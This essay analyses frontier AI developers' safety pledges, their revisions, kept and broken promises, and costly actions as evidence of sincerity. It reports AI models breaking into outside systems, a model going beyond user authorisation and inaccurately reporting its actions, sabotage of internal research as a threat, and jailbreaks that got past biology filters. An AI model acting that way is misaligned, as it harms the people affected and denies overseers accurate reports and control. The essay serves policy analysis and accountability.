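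By contrast, Karnofsky says, the planned protections for more dangerous models felt daunting and abstract. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon. The security goals for existing models had mixed results. Staff disagreed about whether those goals included stopping sophisticated insiders, and Karnofsky worries that the focus on preventing weight theft drew effort away from routine security.

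The evidence suggests that Anthropic's work against jailbreaks gave real but limited protection. Habryka doubted that it would slow a serious attacker, and estimated that someone could get past any model's defences in about ten hours. Others replied that the attack he cited involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's safeguards did not cover at the time. A person involved in that attack said that their team later got past the biological filters too, in roughly 40 hours, and reported the weakness, which has since been fixed.

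Even if the work succeeded, it did so while the old policy's pause commitment was in force, so it supports setting achievable goals but not removing the penalty. Karnofsky thinks the penalty mattered less than everyone at the company knowing that leadership had publicly backed the goal. He says embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews can still motivate people. But the two goals he compares also differed in how soon they were due and how clearly Anthropic had defined them, so his comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

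Better safety work may also encourage developers to go faster. In a version of Gan's model where safety research is 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace. But they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. A developer that meets every goal on its list could still lose part of the benefit by releasing more capable models sooner.

The number of completed goals is therefore a poor measure of whether the new approach works. A better measure is how many hours a skilled outside team needs to get past the safeguards, compared with a year earlier on the same test. Karnofsky's claim gains support if that number rises faster than it did under the old policy while models become no more dangerous in other ways.

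### Admitting what the developer won't do

The last argument is that a developer should not keep a pledge it expects to break, because a false promise can do harm by making people feel safe. Habryka recalls warning people who wanted the United States to beat China in the AI race that China could steal the models. They dismissed the warning because Anthropic had committed to preventing theft. He thinks they would have planned differently if they had known that such security was unachievable. Another commenter, who had discussed security with funders and policy groups, had never heard anyone cite the RSP as a reason for their plans, so the false reassurance may not have spread widely.

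Candour could also help lawmakers if it convinces them that they can't leave safety to the companies, which Karnofsky believes is true. He admits that they might also conclude that developers' safety recommendations are just talk, since the developers won't follow them unless their rivals do too. Another critic thought that a developer recommending rules it doesn't follow would sound like a meat-eater preaching veganism. Karnofsky's case would be stronger if lawmakers cited Anthropic's admission when passing stricter rules, and weaker if rival developers cited it when dropping their own pledges.

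Anthropic could, however, have kept some form of pause pledge and still been honest. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances. He says he has a private document describing them, which he may adapt for publication. Publishing it would also be candid, and would give outsiders something to check.

The case for candour also weakens the case from displacement. Suppose a pause would raise total risk from 5% to 6%. If there was a 10% chance that Anthropic would honour its pledge, keeping the pledge would have added 0.1 percentage points to the expected risk. Karnofsky believes that no frontier developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy. If he is right, the old pledge was unlikely to give a reckless rival the lead, so dropping it did little to reduce that risk.

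## How pledges have been revised and how often they were kept

How much safety is lost when a developer drops a pledge depends on whether the developer would have kept it. Some evidence comes from how developers have rewritten their frameworks and what they have done when promises came due.

### The revisions so far

Anthropic has revised its framework most often. It reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, the fifth version in under five months. Anthropic explains nearly every revision in a changelog at the end of the policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published their first frameworks in 2025.

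| Date and nearby launch | Change | Direction | What the developer published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 15, 2024, a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic 2.0: six months between tests instead of three, fewer fixed rules, a new AI research threshold | Mixed | Reasons, and a list of its own lapses |
| Feb 3, 2025, two months before Llama 4 | Meta: first framework | New | An explanation |
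| Feb 4, 2025, a day before Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google DeepMind 2: a recommended level of security for each threshold | Tighter | An explanation |
| Mar 31, 2025, seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic 2.1: a new weapons threshold, but no promise to define later tests early | Mixed | Reasons |
| Apr 15, 2025, a day before o3 | OpenAI 2: new risk levels, a clause on rivals, persuasion removed | Mixed | Reasons |
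| May 14, 2025, eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic 2.2: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Reasons |
| Aug 20, 2025, six weeks after Grok 4 | xAI: final framework replaces a draft, with limits on some test scores | Tighter | Test results for Grok 4 |
| Sept 22, 2025, eight weeks before Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind 3: a threshold for harmful manipulation, and reviews of some internal use | Tighter | An explanation |
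| Feb 24, 2026, under three weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic 3.0: pause commitment removed, Risk Reports added | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | A long explanation and a Risk Report |
| Apr 2, 2026 | Anthropic 3.1: clearer AI research threshold | Mostly neutral | Reasons |
| Apr 29, 2026 | Anthropic 3.2: trust can request outside review | Tighter | A brief note |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic 3.3: new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the changelog | A one-line reason |
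| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic 3.4: narrower AI research threshold, fewer staff see full Risk Reports, redactions disclosed | Mostly looser | Reasons |
| Aug 18, 2026 | OpenAI: announces a rewrite | Unknown | Reasons, but no text |

Comparing the number of "tighter" and "looser" rows would be misleading, because the revisions differ in size and several loosened one rule while tightening another. Letting the trust request a review, for example, is a small change compared with removing a pause commitment.

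Readers also can't rely on a developer's summary to learn what changed. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities aren't neatly grouped into levels, so the promise added complexity for no benefit. That may be true, but the promise would have required Anthropic to have tests for ASL-4 ready less than two months later, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic listed this change in the changelog but left it out of the shorter summary on its website, where it described version 2.1 as minor, clarifying updates. It has since published marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which make such omissions much easier to catch.

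### Anthropic's own list of lapses

Before the October 2024 revision, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first RSP. It reported four lapses, including the late round of tests that led it to double the testing interval.

In another case, Anthropic staff had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing how well a model works on its own, although on one reading, the policy required them to amend it first. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look safer than it is. The policy also required tests to give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to provide that margin.

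Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the incomplete tests by tracking such gaps. In the other three cases it changed the rules. It lengthened the interval, reworded the ambiguous passage, and dropped the sixfold margin because, it said, nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence.

These changes may all have been sensible, since an unworkable rule doesn't protect anyone. But a developer that rewrites each rule it breaks will always look compliant with its current policy, so outsiders should judge its conduct by the policy in force at the time. Anthropic deserves some credit for making this possible by disclosing the incomplete tests, which outsiders would probably never have learned about otherwise.

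The same revision changed the response to a model that can copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Under the first RSP, this ability would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but under version 2.0 it triggers more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought the ability justified ASL-3 at the level it had first set. It added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which it thought was a better warning of danger. Whether readers see the change as an improvement will depend on which of the two abilities they consider more dangerous.

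### A narrower security standard

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all insiders compromised by a state and all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for an outside party.

Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the biological danger it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question, than from theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. Second, the danger from models that automate AI research came mostly from the models sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

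The second reason is stronger. The first overlooks that theft could lead to the same outcome as a jailbreak. If one employee stole the weights and posted them online, anybody with enough computing power could run the model without classifiers, and Anthropic could not fix the problem afterwards the way it can fix a jailbreak. The small number of people able to do this lowers the chance of theft but not the damage from it. An outsider would need an estimate of how likely such a theft is to weigh the argument properly, and Anthropic didn't give one in the changelog.

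### Redefining the AI research threshold

Anthropic has twice reworded its threshold for counting a model as "highly capable". Its remaining promises to delay a model, and its duty to get outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, apply only to models past that threshold.

In version 3.1, Anthropic set out two ways to cross the threshold. The first was for a model to fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second was for AI progress to run at twice the pace expected without AI's help, if automation was plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend could lead to still faster progress. Anthropic clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace.

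Version 3.4 settles a case that version 3.1 left open. Suppose easy gains are running out, so that methods and computing power together would have improved only threefold in a year without AI's help. With that help they improved ninefold, the same as the year before. Ninefold is two years of threefold progress, so AI has doubled the pace. On a plain reading of version 3.1, that could put the model over the threshold. Under version 3.4 it doesn't, because progress is no faster than the year before.

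Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect the start of runaway improvement, in which AI builds better AI ever faster, and that steady progress is not a sign of this. This is reasonable, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But in this example AI would be doing a large share of the work of building its successors, and the promises to delay still would not apply. The separate category for sabotage would cover some of the danger, though Anthropic promises only to report on it.

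Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people who see a full Risk Report. Before July 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, which was under 4% of its workforce by September, and to give the others a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic wants to protect very sensitive information as it grows, but it also relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and most of them can no longer see everything left out of that version.

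The other changes were smaller. Anthropic must now disclose any redactions, as it already did in its previous report. The information in a report can also be up to 30 days old at publication, so it may not cover the newest models.

The changelog is least helpful on version 3.3. Anthropic wrote only that it had revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The older threshold covered models that could significantly help a moderately funded team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Readers have to compare the two texts to find out whether a model now needs to be more or less dangerous to meet the threshold. Anthropic should have explained this in the changelog because the threshold is so important.

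### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework, which OpenAI replaced in 2025, barred the release of models that the company rated above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). That rating took safeguards into account, so the rule allowed the release of a model that would have been rated above "medium" without them.

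OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the "low" and "medium" ratings and keeps two, High and Critical. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It is rated Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it.

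OpenAI also stopped covering persuasion in the framework and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behavior, because the framework deals with severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because it could not study them fully without classified information.

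Fortune reported that critics objected to the clause that lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must announce any change it makes under that clause. But whenever its safety advisers decide whether the safeguards for a launch are good enough, they must consider, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this counted. An outsider who waited for OpenAI to invoke the clause might therefore miss a decision in which a rival's weak safeguards were the deciding factor.

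The phrase "sufficiently minimize" also makes compliance hard to check. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI can hardly break this standard, because it decides what "sufficiently" means. A promise to withstand 40 hours of attack by a skilled team would be much easier to break, and outsiders would learn more if OpenAI kept it.

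In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Three months later it announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had early evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach to models that are dangerous even during training and testing.

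OpenAI has a strong case for rewriting its safety rules. It had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model behind the break-in because the company had underestimated it. A framework written mostly around release would not have fixed that.

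OpenAI gave no date for the new text and does not appear to have published it by late November 2026. On November 18 it released *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes new safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and from there to the public. These reviews may be better than anything in the 2025 framework. But until OpenAI puts them in a framework, outsiders will find it hard to tell which are promises and which only describe current practice.

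### What the timing of a revision can show

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. Such timing can look suspicious even when it is a coincidence, because frontier developers launch models so often that some revisions will come just before a launch by chance. If a developer launched a model every 60 days (an invented figure) and picked its revision dates at random, each revision would have a 13% chance of falling in the eight days before a launch. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, which would make the chance of at least one such coincidence 68%.

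Stricter rules turn up next to launches as well. Google DeepMind strengthened its framework the day before it launched Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Revisions might also cluster just before launches for an innocent reason. When a company is about to apply a standard for the first time, its staff have to settle what each word requires. Karnofsky's account of staff disagreeing about whether the security goals covered sophisticated insiders fits this. But a company that had just discovered it couldn't meet the standard would also rewrite it then. If a company avoiding a requirement would revise its text in the last two weeks before a launch 60% of the time, and one fixing an ambiguity would do so 40% of the time, the timing is only weak evidence of avoidance. An observer who started out 50% confident that the company was avoiding the requirement should become 60% confident after seeing a revision in those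 two weeks.

It would help much more to know whether Anthropic's security in May 2025 met the older wording. If it did, the revision wasn't needed for the launch. If it didn't, then without the revision Anthropic would have had to improve its security, delay the model or break its policy. An outside security firm could answer this without publishing anything useful to a thief.

A repeated pattern would be stronger evidence than one date. If a developer's looser revisions clustered before launches, its stricter ones didn't, and each looser one removed a rule that the next model was about to break, the timing would be hard to explain as coincidence. No developer has made enough revisions for a proper test. A policy's date can also mislead, because it marks the end of a process that may have taken months. Karnofsky had been pushing for the changes in version 3.0 for a year before they took effect.

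### How scorecards treat silence

A promise to publish a document by a certain date is easy to check. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more companies joined them later. METR, which keeps a list, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. The rest may have had good rules in private, but that would not have fulfilled a promise to publish them.

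Silence is much harder to interpret when a company has promised to do something internally. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments to the US government, such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights. It gave credit only for what a company had disclosed publicly, so a low score may reflect silence rather than a broken promise. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was about half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

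Some of the 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. The average would be 17% if, for example, half the companies protected their weights exactly as promised but only a third of those published the details. Companies have a decent reason to say little about security, so the score shows how much outsiders can confirm but is a poor measure of how many promises were kept. A zero still counts somewhat against a company, because it could disclose that an outside firm had audited its security without revealing how the security works.

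The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, relies more on judgement. A panel of experts grades each company on public evidence and on its answers to a survey, where it can report things it hasn't published. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. A company that ignores the survey is likely to lose marks, so its grade partly reflects how willing it is to respond. Companies that do respond have an incentive to present their own conduct favourably. The grades also cover far more than whether a company kept its word, so a company could get a D for promising little even if it kept every promise it made.

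Another kind of scorecard rates only the text of the pledges. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. It is fair here to mark a company down for a safeguard missing from the text, because the company has not promised it. A high score would show that a company has made good promises, but not whether it keeps them.

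None of these scorecards supports a statement such as "developers keep 60% of their safety pledges". Calculating that would require a full list of promises with clear deadlines and a way to check what happens inside each company. An average would also hide which promises mattered most, since a developer could score 90% after keeping nine easy promises and breaking the one that would have delayed its best model.

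### Promises that came due

OpenAI's best-known missed pledge dates from July 2023, when the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

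Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Leike's wider criticism by saying that Leike was right and the company had much more to do, but he did not publish figures for the team's share of computing power. The promise had more than three years left to run when the team closed, so OpenAI could still have used the computing power for similar work elsewhere. But the promise contained a specific figure, and OpenAI could easily have published its progress towards it.

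Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But anyone could use the model in Google's app within days, so the experimental label did not mean that public access was limited.

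xAI missed two dates in 2025. It had given itself until May to turn its draft framework into a final one, but did not publish it until August 20. On the same day it published a model card for Grok 4, which people had been using for six weeks. Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to xAI, had said soon after the launch that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. If he was right, xAI had done the tests but kept the results from the public. This is a smaller failure than launching an untested model, but for six weeks outsiders had only his word to tell them which it was.

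In April 2025 OpenAI said it would continue to publish its safety findings with each frontier model release. It had launched GPT-4.1 a day earlier without such a report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That was a reasonable description, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time. But a developer that decides which of its models count as "frontier" can control what the promise covers.

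Anthropic has also kept some of its promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the first of these, for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. By early April it had also met two goals on its new Frontier Safety Roadmap. It had written an internal report on how changing the way it keeps user data could improve its safeguards, and it had launched its "moonshot" security projects, after which it replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for those projects. Launching a project is easier than making it succeed, so meeting that goal is weak evidence that Anthropic will meet the harder ones. The sabotage report is better evidence, because Anthropic published it even though it had judged that its policy did not yet require a case of that sort.

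### OpenAI's promise to halt

Keeping any of these promises would have cost a developer less than a pause. OpenAI's framework also contained a promise that might have cost as much, which was to "halt further development" if a model was Critical until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The 2025 text had left those safeguards to be specified later.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point. OpenAI suspended a good deal of work on the model but allowed some training and testing to continue under its strictest security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described the stronger safeguards required.

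Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If the security rules it adopted in August were the missing standard, OpenAI could continue any work that met them, and it appears to have stopped much of the work that didn't. If the standard had to be in the framework, where outsiders could read it and compare it with the company's actions, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it published one. The framework can be read either way, and OpenAI gets to choose which reading applies.

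In April 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Instead, it rated Astra Critical under the 2025 framework. On November 5 it gave the same rating to a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This was not strictly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. But it had foreseen that it would need better rules for such models, and it still had not adopted them when the models arrived more than a year later.

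### Lapses that stay inside the company

Outsiders know about these cases because something that was supposed to be public was missing or late, or because someone told them. Anthropic's incomplete tests were not late or public, so outsiders learned of them only because the company reported them.

Anthropic staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the RSP, and the board hears about all reports every quarter. If a report proves true and involves a serious safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board, but it says only that it "may" tell the public. It also promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether those procedures improved safety. OpenAI likewise lets employees report possible violations and promises to investigate them, but its framework does not require it to publish its findings.

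A developer that reports many lapses may be more careful than one that reports few. Suppose one developer has four lapses in a year and discloses all of them, while another has ten and discloses one. Anyone who counts only disclosed lapses will put more trust in the second developer, which had more lapses, and will give both a reason to disclose less the next year.

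## What developers gave up: costly actions as evidence

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine of its actions that he found hard to reconcile with its talk of caution. Dario Amodei replied with a list of things Anthropic had done in the past year that were good for safety and bad for business. thezvi published both lists.

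Four of Calvin's complaints were about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to accelerate its own research, and reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development work. Calvin also objected to version 3.0 of the RSP and to a separate compliance framework that sets no binding rules for models used only inside the company. His other complaints were about politics. In a letter it later walked back, Anthropic had told Congress that incidents in which Claude broke into strangers' systems were best understood as a misconfiguration. It had also said that "you can't do safety from second place" and circulated a draft bill that would override much state law.

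Amodei cited Anthropic's support for SB 53 (a California AI transparency law), its strict biology filters, its delay in selling its Mythos models widely, and its dispute with the US defence department. He also cited its support for chip export controls, its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, its detailed safety reports, and his own call in June for the government to have the power to block model releases. He called Calvin's first four items ordinary business and defended the rule changes as necessary for flexibility, but accepted that Anthropic could have handled the political matters better.

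Each of them chose the evidence that suited his case. An outsider weighing the whole record would need a list of every occasion when safety and profit conflicted, including those when Anthropic quietly chose profit, and nobody outside the company has one. The items on both lists also differ in how strong they are as evidence. A sincere developer, meaning one that would give up substantial profit to prevent serious harm, might believe it has to lead the industry to influence it. It would then buy computing power as eagerly as a greedy one, so the $500 billion of deals is weak evidence of which kind Anthropic is.

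### Four kinds of cost

A sacrifice is informative only if a less careful developer would have been less likely to make it. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides costly signals into four types according to when the sender bears the cost. With *tying hands*, the sender makes a public commitment and incurs a cost if it backs down. With *sunk costs*, it bears the cost from the start. *Installment costs* arise in the future, for as long as the commitment lasts. *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can recover them through its later actions. The types come from research on how states convince one another of their intentions. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, notes that wars can start when nobody can send a credible signal.

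Five recent actions by Anthropic and OpenAI fit these types roughly as follows:

| Action | Main type of cost | Best public evidence of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos-class models until June 2026 | Installment | Amodei says it lost a good part of a lead of several months |
| Anthropic's biology filters refuse legitimate users | Installment | Amodei says competitors use this to win customers, but gives no figure |
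| Anthropic refuses the defence department's terms | Tying hands | A $200 million contract, plus unknown losses elsewhere |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reducible | None |
| OpenAI pauses training in August and September 2026 | Sunk, with installment costs for monitoring | OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" |

Anthropic's old pause commitment was a case of tying hands, which works only if someone punishes the developer for backing down. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026 and its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so customers evidently didn't punish it much. Installment costs don't depend on anyone punishing the developer. A developer can stop paying them whenever it likes, so outsiders learn something when it keeps paying.

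### Holding back Mythos

Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* says that on April 7 Anthropic published a 244-page report on one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Some of the wait before April may have been routine testing, so the sacrifice probably lasted between two and four months.

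Nobody outside Anthropic has measured what the delay cost, but it can be roughly estimated. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Given the growth between the two quarters, about $11.6 billion of that came in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. If selling Mythos to everyone two months earlier would have raised revenue over those months by a tenth (an invented figure), the delay cost about $760 million.

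That assumes Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the extra customers. In an interview summarised by CEO Interviews, Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially, but also that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, which the company had not planned for. If its chips were already fully used, selling Mythos widely would have meant selling less of something else, so the delay cost Anthropic only the difference in profit between the two.

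Publicity is another possible explanation. Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* describes a seven-year routine of "scare, hype, release." In 2019 OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages. Amodei led the team that built it, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. But a company that only wanted attention could have ended the delay after a few weeks of headlines.

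Fear of the government is a stronger alternative explanation for the slow release. In June the US Department of Commerce put export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Any developer that expected such restrictions would have had reason to release the models slowly. OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, so Anthropic is not the only developer to restrict a model that is good at hacking.

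The delay is still moderate evidence of sincerity. If a sincere developer would have held the model back 60% of the time and an insincere one 30%, the likelihood ratio is 2, and an outsider who was 50% confident that the developer was sincere should now be 67% confident. How well the restriction worked is a separate question. About forty companies had access, and Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group also gained access on the first day through a contractor's account.

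### Refusing biologists

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block many legitimate scientists. Amodei says that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive.

Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million biology questions are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It refuses about 100,000 harmless questions. If Anthropic makes the filter strict enough to catch 99, and it now wrongly blocks 3%, it refuses about 300,000. Stopping four more dangerous requests has meant refusing 200,000 more harmless ones. (All these figures are invented.)

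Amodei gives no figure for the lost business. If biomedical customers would otherwise have brought in an extra 1% of revenue, the filters cost Anthropic about $330 million in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic knows how many questions it blocks and how many customers complain, so it could publish a better estimate.

A developer that cared only about money would filter too, because an attack traced to its model could bring ruinous lawsuits. But Anthropic's competitors face the same risk and, if Amodei is right, have chosen looser filters. Legal risk therefore doesn't explain the difference well, though Anthropic may be more afraid of lawsuits than they are. Outsiders can check Amodei's claim by asking each developer's model the same harmless biology questions and counting the refusals.

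The filters mostly protect the potential victims of an attack, who pay Anthropic nothing, and customers mainly experience them as a nuisance. Because of this, and because they are a daily burden on Anthropic, the filters are probably the best evidence of sincerity among the five actions. That evidence concerns biological weapons in particular. The filters also show that Anthropic has kept up a protection it promised to keep.

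### The dispute with the defence department

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the defence department labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

The direct cost was small. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* put Anthropic's contract with the department at $200 million, about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Other agencies were paying almost nothing. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC* reported that Anthropic had offered them Claude for $1 for a year. The larger danger was that military contractors would also drop Claude. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of possible "material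 revenue losses" but did not estimate them.

Anthropic grew rapidly in the months after the refusal, but it could not have known beforehand that its business would come through unharmed. A sacrifice should be judged by what the company could expect at the time. Amodei says the stance could have seriously damaged the company's future, which seems a fair assessment of a dispute with its own government.

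Anthropic might also have lost some staff if it had given in, and its refusal presumably impressed customers who dislike military uses of AI. Yet OpenAI, which also needs to keep its staff, announced a deal for classified networks within hours, and according to Atlas Daily, that deal left broad room for military use. If the two companies were offered similar terms, their different answers are fairly strong evidence that Anthropic will risk a great deal for some principles, though they don't show that preventing catastrophic accidents is one of them.

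### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it said it had shelved the release because the model had not met its standards. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not accurately report what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The timing was awkward because OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and the company would have one less product to show there.

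There is no public estimate of what pausing GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI. The company could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra sales that a better model would have brought, and it can recover some of those if it releases a corrected version. The model it held back was a real improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks.

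However, a program that does things its user hasn't approved and then misreports them is also a bad product. OpenAI had planned to put the model into its coding tool, where customers would have been the first to suffer. A company with no interest in public safety might have held it back just to avoid releasing a defective product.

OpenAI was also under pressure. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), the company's models had broken into Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database, and Senator Chris Van Hollen said on September 12 that GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, should come off the market unless OpenAI could guarantee its safety. Another accident that autumn could have been very expensive for OpenAI.

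The decision therefore counts only slightly in OpenAI's favour. It would count for more if OpenAI showed that it had set the pass mark before seeing the results. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, but the newspaper did not say which ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*.

### Pausing after an accident

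In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on August 18. Research on other projects and work on existing products continued.

OpenAI said the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" but did not give a total. It estimated that its new monitoring would use computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. This is an installment cost, and a substantial one if OpenAI keeps the monitoring running. The only outside estimate covers just the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, leaving out the pause and the engineering work. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts told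 Fortune this computing power had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Outsiders can't learn much about the cost of the pause by counting idle chips, because OpenAI could have used them for something else, and the main loss from a pause is the delay to later models.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But it also announced that it had suspended some work immediately after the break-in, so the incident forced at least part of the response. OpenAI was also under pressure from its staff. It had recently lost its heads of ethics and safety systems, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom said more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Freedman also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing badly behaved models.

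After a break-in like this, nearly any developer would stop and look for the fault. If a sincere developer would pause 90% of the time and an insincere one 70%, a pause should raise an outsider's estimate that the developer is sincere only from 50% to 56%. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses how hard a signal would be to fake. A pause may also be easier to fake than a withheld product, because customers can see that a model is not on sale but can't see whether a training run has stopped.

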